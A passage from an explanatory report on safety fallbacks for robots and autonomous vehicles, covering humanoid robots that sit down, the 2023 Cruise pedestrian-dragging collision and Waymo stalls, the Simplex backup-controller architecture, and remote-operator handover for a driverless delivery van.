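The robot can vary its response, though. If a person is too close for it to sit down safely, it can keep both feet on the floor and stand almost still with the power on, then sit once there is room. Even a partial descent helps, because the energy of a fall is proportional to the height of the centre of mass. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 metres removes a third of the energy. But the robot has to stay balanced while it bends, possibly with a load of up to 50 pounds in its hands. Holding a 50-pound load 40 centimetres in front of the robot's own centre of mass moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 6 centimetres, and dropping the load would suddenly shift it back.

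A crouched robot, like any halted robot, is an obstacle, and somebody carrying a large box may fail to see it and trip over it. But a fallen robot would also be in the way, and barriers take up space all the time. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that customers cannot surround each of 150 robots with a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". Sitting down occasionally in a quiet warehouse is much less disruptive than permanent barriers. A robot that sits whenever somebody passes would get little done in a busy warehouse, though, and stepping aside or standing still may be better there.

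A more serious objection is that the robot has to recognise a person before it can respond. Wheeled warehouse robots can keep their distance from everything, but Wise pointed out that a humanoid's job is to touch things, so it has to tell a person from a shelf. Digit 5 uses AI for this. The independent safety controller can help if the main software fails, but it can't make the robot sit down for a person the detector has missed. The detector can also cause false stops.

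Agility Robotics proposes that developers measure how well the AI performs, identify the causes of its failures, and keep monitoring it after deployment in case conditions change or its performance drifts. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company is also working with FORT Robotics on sensing from outside the robot. An external sensor could detect somebody behind a shelf that blocks the robot's own view. These precautions are reasonable, but the case for removing the barriers depends on the measured rates of missed people and false stops, which *Built for the Real World* does not give.

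Finally, sitting down is a powered movement. If a knee motor fails, the robot may be unable to lower itself, and a command to sit could make the fall worse. Reserve power would help with a dead battery but not with a broken motor. New Equipment Digest's *Digit*, a product listing for an earlier version, describes the robot as able to slow a fall with its arms. That may protect the robot, but it is less useful to a person underneath. Prather and Keller also suggest physical measures, such as soft contact points, air bags and overhead gantries in hazardous areas.

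Sitting down is a good response when the robot is working properly, has detected a person early enough, and has room to sit. Failures of the motors or the person detector need separate protection. Until tests show that this protection works, keeping people outside the area where the robot could fall is safer.

### Telling people what the robot is doing

Someone who sees a robot drop to its knees may not know why. Tangermann joked that the robot in the video was cowering in fear, but a worker could just as easily think it had broken down and walk over to help. A short message would prevent this: "Sitting down because someone is nearby. Will stand up when the aisle is clear." The second sentence matters because standing up brings back the risk of a fall.

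The study group collected opinions on how humanoids should communicate from 50 responses to a survey of experts and laypeople and from interviews with 12 non-engineers in the United States. The survey responses gave three purposes for communication: showing what the robot is about to do, reporting its state, and describing its task and surroundings, including whether it has detected the people nearby.

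Many respondents suggested speech, which can give a reason more precisely than a light. But speech is hard to hear in a noisy factory and doesn't work for everyone, so Prather and Keller recommend combining it with lights, movement or a screen. Coloured lights need agreed meanings, and constant beeping can tire people. The interviewees also wanted the option of plain-language explanations, spoken or on a display.

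These opinions about what robots should do do not show that any signal prevents injuries. The study group notes that some respondents who warned against expecting too much of humanoids had very high expectations themselves. Several wanted a robot to understand natural language and explain its reasoning, which the group considers too demanding for a minimum requirement.

A human-like signal can also cause overtrust. Respondents thought that a humanoid's shape already leads people to overestimate how much it notices. If a robot turns its head and greets one worker, a second worker behind the robot may assume that it has noticed them too. A detection signal should make clear whom the robot has detected, and it is only as reliable as the detector.

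A robot has almost no time to explain a fall while it is happening. The robot in the example takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the floor from a 2-degree lean, which is enough time for a loud warning but not for a reason. Workers therefore need to know beforehand how far away to stand and what the warning means. The robot can explain a controlled descent as it starts one and give the details afterwards.

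### The standard for robots that balance

Safety standards for robots mostly assume a base that stays upright without power. Prather and Keller describe how this makes the standards hard to apply to walking humanoids. Most standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, for example, but a humanoid may have to take another step or swing an arm to avoid falling, and either movement could hit somebody.

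Measuring reliability is also difficult. Engineers usually rate a safety function by how many dangerous failures they expect per hour. But a humanoid can fall while every component is working, if someone pushes it too hard or the floor is slippery. The study group therefore wants tests of the whole behaviour as well, similar to those that developers of automated vehicles use. In one proposed test, engineers would destabilise the robot and measure whether it reaches a safe posture, how long that takes and how hard it hits the ground. The group found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids, and it acknowledges that good results on a fixed set of tests may not carry over to real work.

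A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill part of this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include both legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. The study group described the standard as a new project in September 2025. By mid-2026, ISO had begun consulting on a committee draft, so the requirements could still change before publication.

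Robot makers have a large role in writing the standard. According to Tech Briefs, the project leader, Kevin Reese, works for Agility Robotics. The leaders of the US delegation also include Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who co-wrote the study group's chapter on stability. They know these machines well, but their employers will benefit if the requirements are easy to meet.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It would not cover a humanoid working in a care home, where people may be least able to get out of the way. A second part of the standard will cover how companies install and use these robots. Digit 5 is designed for the industrial sites that the first part covers, but its first customers may receive it before the standard is finished.

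## Robotaxis that pull over or stop in the road

Unlike a humanoid robot, a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) stays upright when its power fails, so the main concern for its safety layer is where the car stops. If it stops in a traffic lane, another car may hit it or an ambulance may be unable to get past. Pulling over first requires the software to have an accurate picture of everything around and underneath the car.

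### The minimal risk condition

An automated car that cannot continue normally can drive on under tighter limits, pull over, or stop in its lane. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, chose between these according to how much driving ability a fault had left. The ranking appears in two investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission:

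| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs a service | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over, parks and turns on its hazard lights |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main self-driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
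| 5 | Total loss of the main self-driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The last three states end in a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering association SAE International. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that J3016 describes only a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be the lowest available, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope. A car stopped at the kerb or in a traffic lane can meet this description, but one that finishes its trip slowly cannot, because it is still moving.

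California's regulations require more. They define the minimal risk condition as "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to when its automated system fails or a human driver does not take over on request. But like Cruise's ranking, this definition depends on a failure of the system or the driver, so it does not cover a car in working order whose software has misjudged its surroundings, as happened in San Francisco in October 2023.

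### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with no passengers was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars crossed the junction towards a crosswalk that a woman had entered against the pedestrian signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the collision from the car's sensor data and video. The table combines its timeline with details that Koopman drew from the same material. Times are in seconds from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

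| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The Cruise car's software detects the woman and correctly classifies her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the Cruise car's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the Cruise car is moving at 17.6 mph |
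| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends the first braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with the woman underneath |
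| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman criticizes the car for speeding up earlier, the whole time she was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the Cruise car's own path, but not whether they would hit each other.

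### Why the car moved again

After an impact, Cruise's software chose a response based on the type of object and the side of the car that was hit. It determined the side from the object's tracked position just before contact. At that moment the woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar (laser scanners) could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

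After a frontal impact, the software would have kept the car where it was. Exponent calls this an "emergency stop", but in this report's terms it is a protective stop, because no person triggers it. A side impact counted as less severe and triggered an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of traffic. The software had also stopped applying the label "pedestrian" by then, but Exponent found that this did not change the response, because the software treated everything except vehicles as a vulnerable person.

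The car should still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another.

A much simpler check ended the dragging. It tested whether the wheels were turning as they should and needed no information about pedestrians. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, which put the car into a degraded state and made it stop. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise's handling of the collision. Koopman notes that the degraded state slowed the car gradually, and it took another three seconds to come to rest.

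Pulling over is normally the gentler fallback, but here it made the woman's injuries worse, and the car should have stopped in its lane. The software correctly detected a collision but made the mistake of basing its response on the exact location of the impact, which the sensors could not reliably determine. The energy-limited arm described earlier handles similar uncertainty better because it applies its stricter limit whenever it cannot rule out clamping someone. A car could likewise treat every impact as frontal unless its sensors clearly show otherwise. Exponent states that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

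Koopman recommends that after a collision a car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. The Cruise car waited 0.05 seconds. Staff in Arizona connected to its cameras within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Waiting might not have been enough, because the remote team described the accident as a "minor collision" even though one operator reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet. Koopman suggests that the car may have moved so soon because of public criticism of earlier Cruise cars that had blocked traffic. If so, an effort to keep cars from blocking traffic made them more likely to move when it was unsafe.

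### What Cruise told the regulators

The car's cameras and logs had recorded the dragging. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer wrote in the company's chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, found that more than 100 employees had received this information before the company briefed officials later that day.

Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions, on the theory that the video would speak for itself. The results varied:

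- **The federal road safety agency, NHTSA,** did not see the end of the video because of a poor internet connection. At least two people present also recalled that the presenter paused it after the impact and forgot to resume. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon, but its written report left the dragging out, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. A follow-up report stated that there were no updates.
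- **California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)** maintains that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered the video recalled playing all of it. Three thought that there might have been a brief mention of the car reaching a "minimal risk condition".
- **Journalists** saw a shorter video that left out the dragging. Cruise's press team kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior managers had discussed the dragging.
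- **San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments** saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

Mentioning a minimal risk condition would have been technically accurate, but Quinn Emanuel concluded that it would not have told the officials that a person was trapped under the car. An automatic explanation drawn from the car's own decision record could have failed in the same way. It might have read, "Side collision detected. Moving to the outermost lane." That would have accurately described the software's reasons but misled readers about the accident. After a collision, an explanation also has to cover what the car physically did, and it should keep the sensor readings separate from the software's interpretation of them.

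The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and the omission. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reported that the recall covered software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

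Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and its evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators, whom it did not interview. However, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors deferred the case in return for Cruise's agreement to pay $500,000 and report on its compliance for three years. Koopman argues that Cruise's communication, more than the crash, arguably forced it to shut down its operations.

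### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Two years later, robotaxis in the same city failed in the opposite way. On 20 December 2025, a power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers put out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

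According to Waymo's account of the power cut, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked the road while they waited for an answer.

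A backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At five requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will get an answer in ten minutes. This invented example shows why a check that works for a single car can fail for a fleet. Requests normally come from different places at different times, but a power cut makes many cars send them at once.

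Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Staff may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car as though it were alone on the road.

Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which is good evidence that they could usually handle a junction without working lights. It attributes the gridlock mainly to the number of failed traffic lights and calls its own delays a contributing factor. But its account doesn't include how many cars got stuck or for how long, so it is hard to judge how serious the stalls were or how much of the blame is Waymo's.

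As the power cut continued, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then announced it would give the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders.

Telling the cars about the power cut is a sensible remedy because it settles the same question for all of them at once. Hiring more people to answer requests would only raise the number of requests at which a backlog starts. But a car that requests confirmation less often also has fewer chances to be corrected, so the change needs testing against both kinds of error. Koopman wanted regulators to go further, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)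 that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove that its cars can handle an earthquake.

### Stalls and wrong turns in 2026

Waymo's cars have since stalled in groups for other reasons. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident register. Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them. Waymo attributed the disruption to congestion. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the idling cars blocked traffic for hours.

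The flat batteries show a weakness in the idea of a "stable stopped" condition. A waiting robotaxi still has to power its computers and sensors. If the battery runs out before a gap opens for it to pull over, it will block the road until a tow truck removes it. A fallback that involves waiting therefore needs a limit based on the remaining charge, with enough in reserve to reach the roadside.

Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, and several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through. Stopping at deep water may be the right choice for a single car, even if it blocks the road, but the better fallback was to have fewer cars out. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company had tracked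 the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m. It acted sooner before the next storms. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that it announced a pause on 23 November, ahead of the bad weather forecast for Thanksgiving. Pausing early leaves people without rides, but it takes the cars off the road while they can still drive themselves to a depot.

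That year, Waymo's cars also kept moving when they should have stopped. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall in June after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. On 17 November, the day before the flood, the company had to stop driving on California's freeways after more encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Neither report links the construction-zone errors to the changes Waymo made after the power cut. They show that a single fleet can make both mistakes, so making every car more cautious or more decisive would not solve the problem.

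### Telling the two errors apart

The two errors differ in how quickly they do harm and whether anyone can undo it. The Cruise car dragged the woman for seven seconds, and no later correction could reverse her injuries. A stalled car does little damage by blocking a lane for that long, but the harm grows with the length of the wait and the number of cars involved, and it can become serious if a fire engine is stuck behind them.

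By the first section's rule for intervening, a car should stay put when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *p* is here the probability that moving would hurt somebody, *L* is the harm that would do and *C* is the harm done by blocking the road. If *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 1 for a short wait, the car should stay where it is even if the chance of hurting somebody is only 0.1%. Just after a collision with something that is not a vehicle, the chance is surely higher than that. If many cars have blocked a main road for half an hour, *C* might be 100, which raises the threshold to about 9%. The chance may well be lower than that for a car that has hit nothing and has a clear view of the kerb.

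The car therefore first needs to establish whether it has touched anything. The Cruise car had detected the collision. Its software had also tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute and then lost her at the moment of impact, which was evidence that a person was missing. Her legs were visible in a side camera until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person. A rule that kept the car still until it had accounted for everyone it was tracking before the impact would have prevented the dragging. The rule would cause few false stops, because it would apply only after a collision.

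The stalled Waymo cars also lacked information about the extent of the power cut. A car at a single dark junction cannot easily tell whether one traffic light is broken or a third of the city has lost power, but reports from other cars or the electricity company could settle that. Each car also needed to know how long an answer would take. If the expected wait is ten minutes and the car has hit nothing, it can look for a safe place at the roadside and wait there. Knowing the expected wait would also help people nearby, because hazard lights don't show whether a stopped car will move in ten seconds or needs a tow truck.

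An earthquake, the case Koopman raised, could require both decisions at once. Traffic lights might fail across the city while falling debris hits some of the cars, and the mobile network that connects the cars to remote staff might fail too. Each car would then have to determine from its own sensors whether it had hit a person or a piece of masonry, and whether to clear the road for an ambulance or stay where it was.

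## Backup controllers that keep a safe way out

A robotaxi whose battery runs flat in a traffic jam can no longer pull over. A safety layer can prevent this by checking, while everything still works, that the robot can reach a safe state, and by taking over just before the robot no longer can. The Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this kind.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex pairs two controllers, which are programs that turn sensor readings into commands for the motors. The main controller is capable but so complicated that nobody can prove it will always behave safely. The backup controller is simple enough to verify, though it may be slow or clumsy. While the main controller runs the machine, a decision module continually checks that the backup could still keep the machine safe, and switches to the backup before that becomes impossible.

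In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented Simplex as a way to introduce new control software while a machine keeps running. Their example was a process that semiconductor factories use to deposit thin films. Lui Sha, who co-wrote that paper, generalized the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

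*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but prevent it from adding, changing or deleting any, then check whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct and usually fast, even if the fast program has bugs.

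A robot's commands can be hard to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is a decision module that rejects any command that might take the machine beyond the point where the backup controller can stabilise it, and allows all others. The main controller can therefore still make strange or wasteful moves, as long as the backup can recover from them.

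The Boeing 777 works this way. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. A backup can also be much cruder. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

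Engineers still have to verify the parts around the main controller. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the decision module, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers have assumed.

### The recoverable region and the switching rule

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible and recoverable states. A robot's state is everything that determines what it can do next, such as its position, speed and heading. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. It is recoverable if it is admissible and the backup controller would keep the robot in recoverable states from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable because a moving robot has inertia. For example, a robot one metre from a wall may be moving too fast to avoid hitting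 it.

Let *R* be the set of recoverable states and *x*′ the state the robot would reach by the next check if it carried out the main controller's command. If *x*′ is in *R*, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while the robot is still in *R*. A common shortcut is to shrink *R* by the furthest the state can move in one time step and switch to the backup as soon as the robot leaves the smaller region. The shield for robot arms described earlier follows the same principle, with a braking manoeuvre as its backup.

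Suppose a hospital delivery robot rolls towards a parked bed at 1.5 metres per second, and its backup controller simply brakes. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage and then slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. The robot covers 0.3 metres before braking and 1.125 metres while braking, so it needs 1.425 metres in total. In general, at speed *v*, with a delay *T* and a braking rate *a*, the robot can recover if its distance *d* from the obstacle satisfies

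*d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can move another 0.15 metres between checks, so the switch should come at 1.575 metres. The table shows the effect of switching at other distances.

| Distance from the bed at the switch | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.3 m | Hits the bed at 1.5 m/s, just as the brakes engage |
| 1.0 m | Hits the bed at 0.92 m/s |
| 1.425 m | Stops just as it touches the bed |
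| 1.575 m | Stops 0.15 m short |
| 3.0 m | Stops 1.575 m short |

A monitor that reacts at 0.3 metres detects the danger correctly, but too late to prevent a collision. One that reacts at 3 metres prevents the collision but also stops the robot for every bed, trolley and wall that the main controller was about to steer around. On a busy ward, that could mean a false stop every few seconds.

The formula avoids many of these false stops because the distance depends on speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs only 0.225 metres. A main controller that slows down as it approaches can park right next to the bed without triggering the backup.

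The calculation holds only if its assumptions are true. If the floor is wet and the robot slows by only 0.8 metres per second every second, it needs about 1.71 metres to stop, and a switch at 1.575 metres ends in a collision at almost 0.5 metres per second. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha write in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software faults well but may not work after a physical failure, because the failure changes how the machine responds. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, suggest that future robots also monitor whether the assumptions behind their safety conditions still hold. The hospital robot could compare how hard it brakes at each ordinary stop with the value in the formula, and drive more slowly if the two no longer match.

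### How far ahead the monitor has to look

An October 2026 experiment shows how much a small timing error can matter. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that could deliver parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its backup steered it back to the path instead of stopping it, and the main controller then resumed.

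To calculate the recoverable region, Jäger and colleagues first divided the possible combinations of sideways error and heading error into small cells. They then computed whether the backup would always bring the robot back from each cell without crossing the 1-metre limit. This took a laptop about 100 minutes for each version of the backup. After that, the robot only had to look up its predicted state, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within its 50-millisecond control cycle.

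If the calculated region is too small, the monitor switches earlier than necessary. This happens partly because recovery is harder on a sharp bend than on a gentle one, so a single region that is safe for every bend excludes many states from which the robot could recover on the current bend. Jäger and colleagues therefore calculated separate regions for different curvatures, and the robot combined those that matched the path ahead.

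They then introduced faults that reversed the main controller's steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation, it was enough to predict the robot's state one control cycle, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from its path. On the real robot, the same setting failed badly. These are the combined results for three backup arrangements on circular paths of three sizes:

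| Prediction | Interventions by the backup | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s ahead | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s ahead | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s ahead | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s ahead | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations treated the robot as if it could change its speed and direction instantly, but a real robot takes time to respond, and its wheels slip. Ignoring these effects is like leaving the 0.2-second delay out of the hospital robot's calculation. Predicting further ahead compensates for the missing delay by making the robot switch earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found how far ahead to predict by trial, so the mathematical proof no longer covers the real machine. Seventy interventions without a breach is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%.

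The three breaches at 0.5 seconds all occurred when the robot had two backups. One drove at 1 metre per second and could recover from more states, and the other drove at 1.5 metres per second and could recover faster. In simulation, the combination let the main controller stray further before a backup had to intervene. On the real robot, the breaches happened when the system switched directly to the faster backup during an intervention. When used alone at the same setting, each backup stayed within the limit, which supports the earlier argument that every extra fallback adds transitions that engineers must test.

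In the final test, a neural network that had learned to drive by copying a person steered the robot around an urban test track. The monitor checked 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. This shows that the safety layer can let a competent main controller drive with few interruptions. But the network made few mistakes, so the runs tested the backup only lightly. The monitor checked only the robot's distance from the path, so the robot would need another monitor to protect a pedestrian standing on the path.

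### Switching, filtering and blending

Simplex switches completely from one controller to the other. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the robot safe, which interferes less with the task. Jäger and colleagues point out that the filter may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every control cycle. They also note that it can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors.

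Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. The movement is smoother, but the commands can cancel out. If the main controller steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, the blended command can send the robot straight into it.

Simplex can also switch rapidly back and forth between controllers if it returns control as soon as the robot re-enters the recoverable region. Jäger and colleagues' system waits to return control until the robot is well inside that region, in a smaller area around the planned path. A similar rule for the hospital robot might be to brake at 1.575 metres but not speed up again until the way is clear for 2.5 metres.

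### A parcel van that hands over to a remote operator

The delivery robot's backup could finish the job because it only had to return to a known path. A van that encounters a rubbish bin in a narrow street may have no verified way past it. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stops the van and then brings in a person. Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany developed it for VanAssist, a project on driverless vans that follow postal workers on their rounds.

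The onboard part of the van's safety layer, called a dependability cage, has two monitors. One calculates a safe zone in front of the van from its speed and steering, and treats the lidar points inside it as an obstacle if there are more than a set number. The other measures how sharp the camera image is. A blurred image may mean that leaves are covering the lens or that there isn't enough light.

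If either monitor finds a problem, the cage stops the van and alerts an operator in a remote control centre, who sees live sensor data and chooses what happens next. The van has four driving modes:

| Mode | Who drives | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous driving | The van's software | The van's software |
| Limited autonomous driving | The van's software, with a smaller safe zone | The software and the operator together |
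| Remote manual driving | The operator | The operator |
| Stop | Nobody | The operator |

Aniculaesei and colleagues call the last mode an emergency stop, although it is a protective stop when the cage triggers it. The van can stop by itself, but only the operator can return it to full autonomy. This is sensible because a mistaken stop usually only delays the van, but it could collide with something if it returned to full autonomy by mistake.

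The right response depends on the obstacle. If a bin blocks part of the lane, the operator switches the van to limited autonomy, and it drives past slowly with a smaller safe zone. The operator watches throughout and restores full autonomy once the van has passed the bin. If somebody is playing with a ball in the street, the operator waits until they leave. If leaves cover the camera, no remote command will help, so the operator has to ask the postal worker to wipe the lens.

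### What the van tests covered

The researchers first ran these scenarios with a one-eighth-scale model car on a track made of black mats, then with a full-sized electric van called PLUTO on a test track in Brunswick. With the van, sunlight and a larger number of lidar sensors produced false points that the team had not seen with the model and had to filter out. The van also handled so differently from the model that they had to recalibrate the safe zone with new test drives.

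On the track, Aniculaesei and colleagues drove the van towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 metres per second (18 to 72 kilometres per hour) and placed a translucent bag over the camera. The cage detected both problems and requested a stop. These tests show that the monitors, the mode changes and the operator's controls work together on a real vehicle. But the evaluation was qualitative, and they do not give the number of runs, the stopping distances, or the rates of false stops and missed hazards.

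The paper gives few figures, and one of them is hard to interpret. It says the system requested the stop "1 m before impact". Even at 5 metres per second, stopping within 1 metre would require braking at 12.5 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity and more than most road vehicles can achieve. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the van would need about 3 metres to stop from its lowest test speed and 37 metres from its highest. The figure therefore cannot be the distance left when the van began to brake, unless the van hit the object.

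The researchers also designed the driving-mode selector so that engineers can verify it by model checking, in which a program checks every state the software can reach for rule violations. This can rule out mistakes such as an undefined mode between two handovers, but it can't show whether the lidar will detect a child. The researchers also assume in their safety argument that delays between the van and the control centre, and between the sensors and the software, are negligible.

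### If the link or the operator is slow

A van that has already stopped does not depend on the operator to avoid the collision, so a slow answer mainly means that the van blocks the street for longer. That can become serious when many vehicles need help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

That changes once the van is moving again and the operator shares responsibility for it. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 1 second to react, and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to get back. At a cautious 2 metres per second, the van travels 3.2 metres before it starts to brake. An operator can notice things that the monitors miss, but cannot be the only protection for somebody who steps out from behind the bin. The onboard monitor must still be able to stop the van, even with its smaller safe zone.

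Remote manual driving is even more exposed, because a lost connection leaves nobody in control. The usual remedy is a timeout that stops the van if no valid message arrives within, say, half a second. A similar rule made early versions of Digit fall over, but a van stays upright when it stops. Aniculaesei and colleagues assume a fast network and point to one that covers 280 kilometres of road in Lower Saxony, but they leave connecting to it for future work.

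They also want to remove the initial stop in some cases. The van would switch directly to limited autonomy and steer around the obstacle while the operator watched. This would block fewer streets, but the operator would lose the time that the stop now gives them to understand the scene. If the operator is part of the fallback, *T* in the switching formula must include their response time. With a total delay of 1.6 seconds, a van moving at 10 metres per second travels 16 metres before braking begins. It would have to request help that much earlier or slow down while it waits.

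### A fast detector and a slow language model

A drone that must land somewhere else faces the same delay if a language model chooses the landing site. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, treat the delay as part of the planning problem. Their system, AESOP, is meant for dangers that depend on the meaning of a scene. For example, an ordinary monitor of a drone's position and speed would not detect a problem if the drone made a perfect landing on a burning roof.

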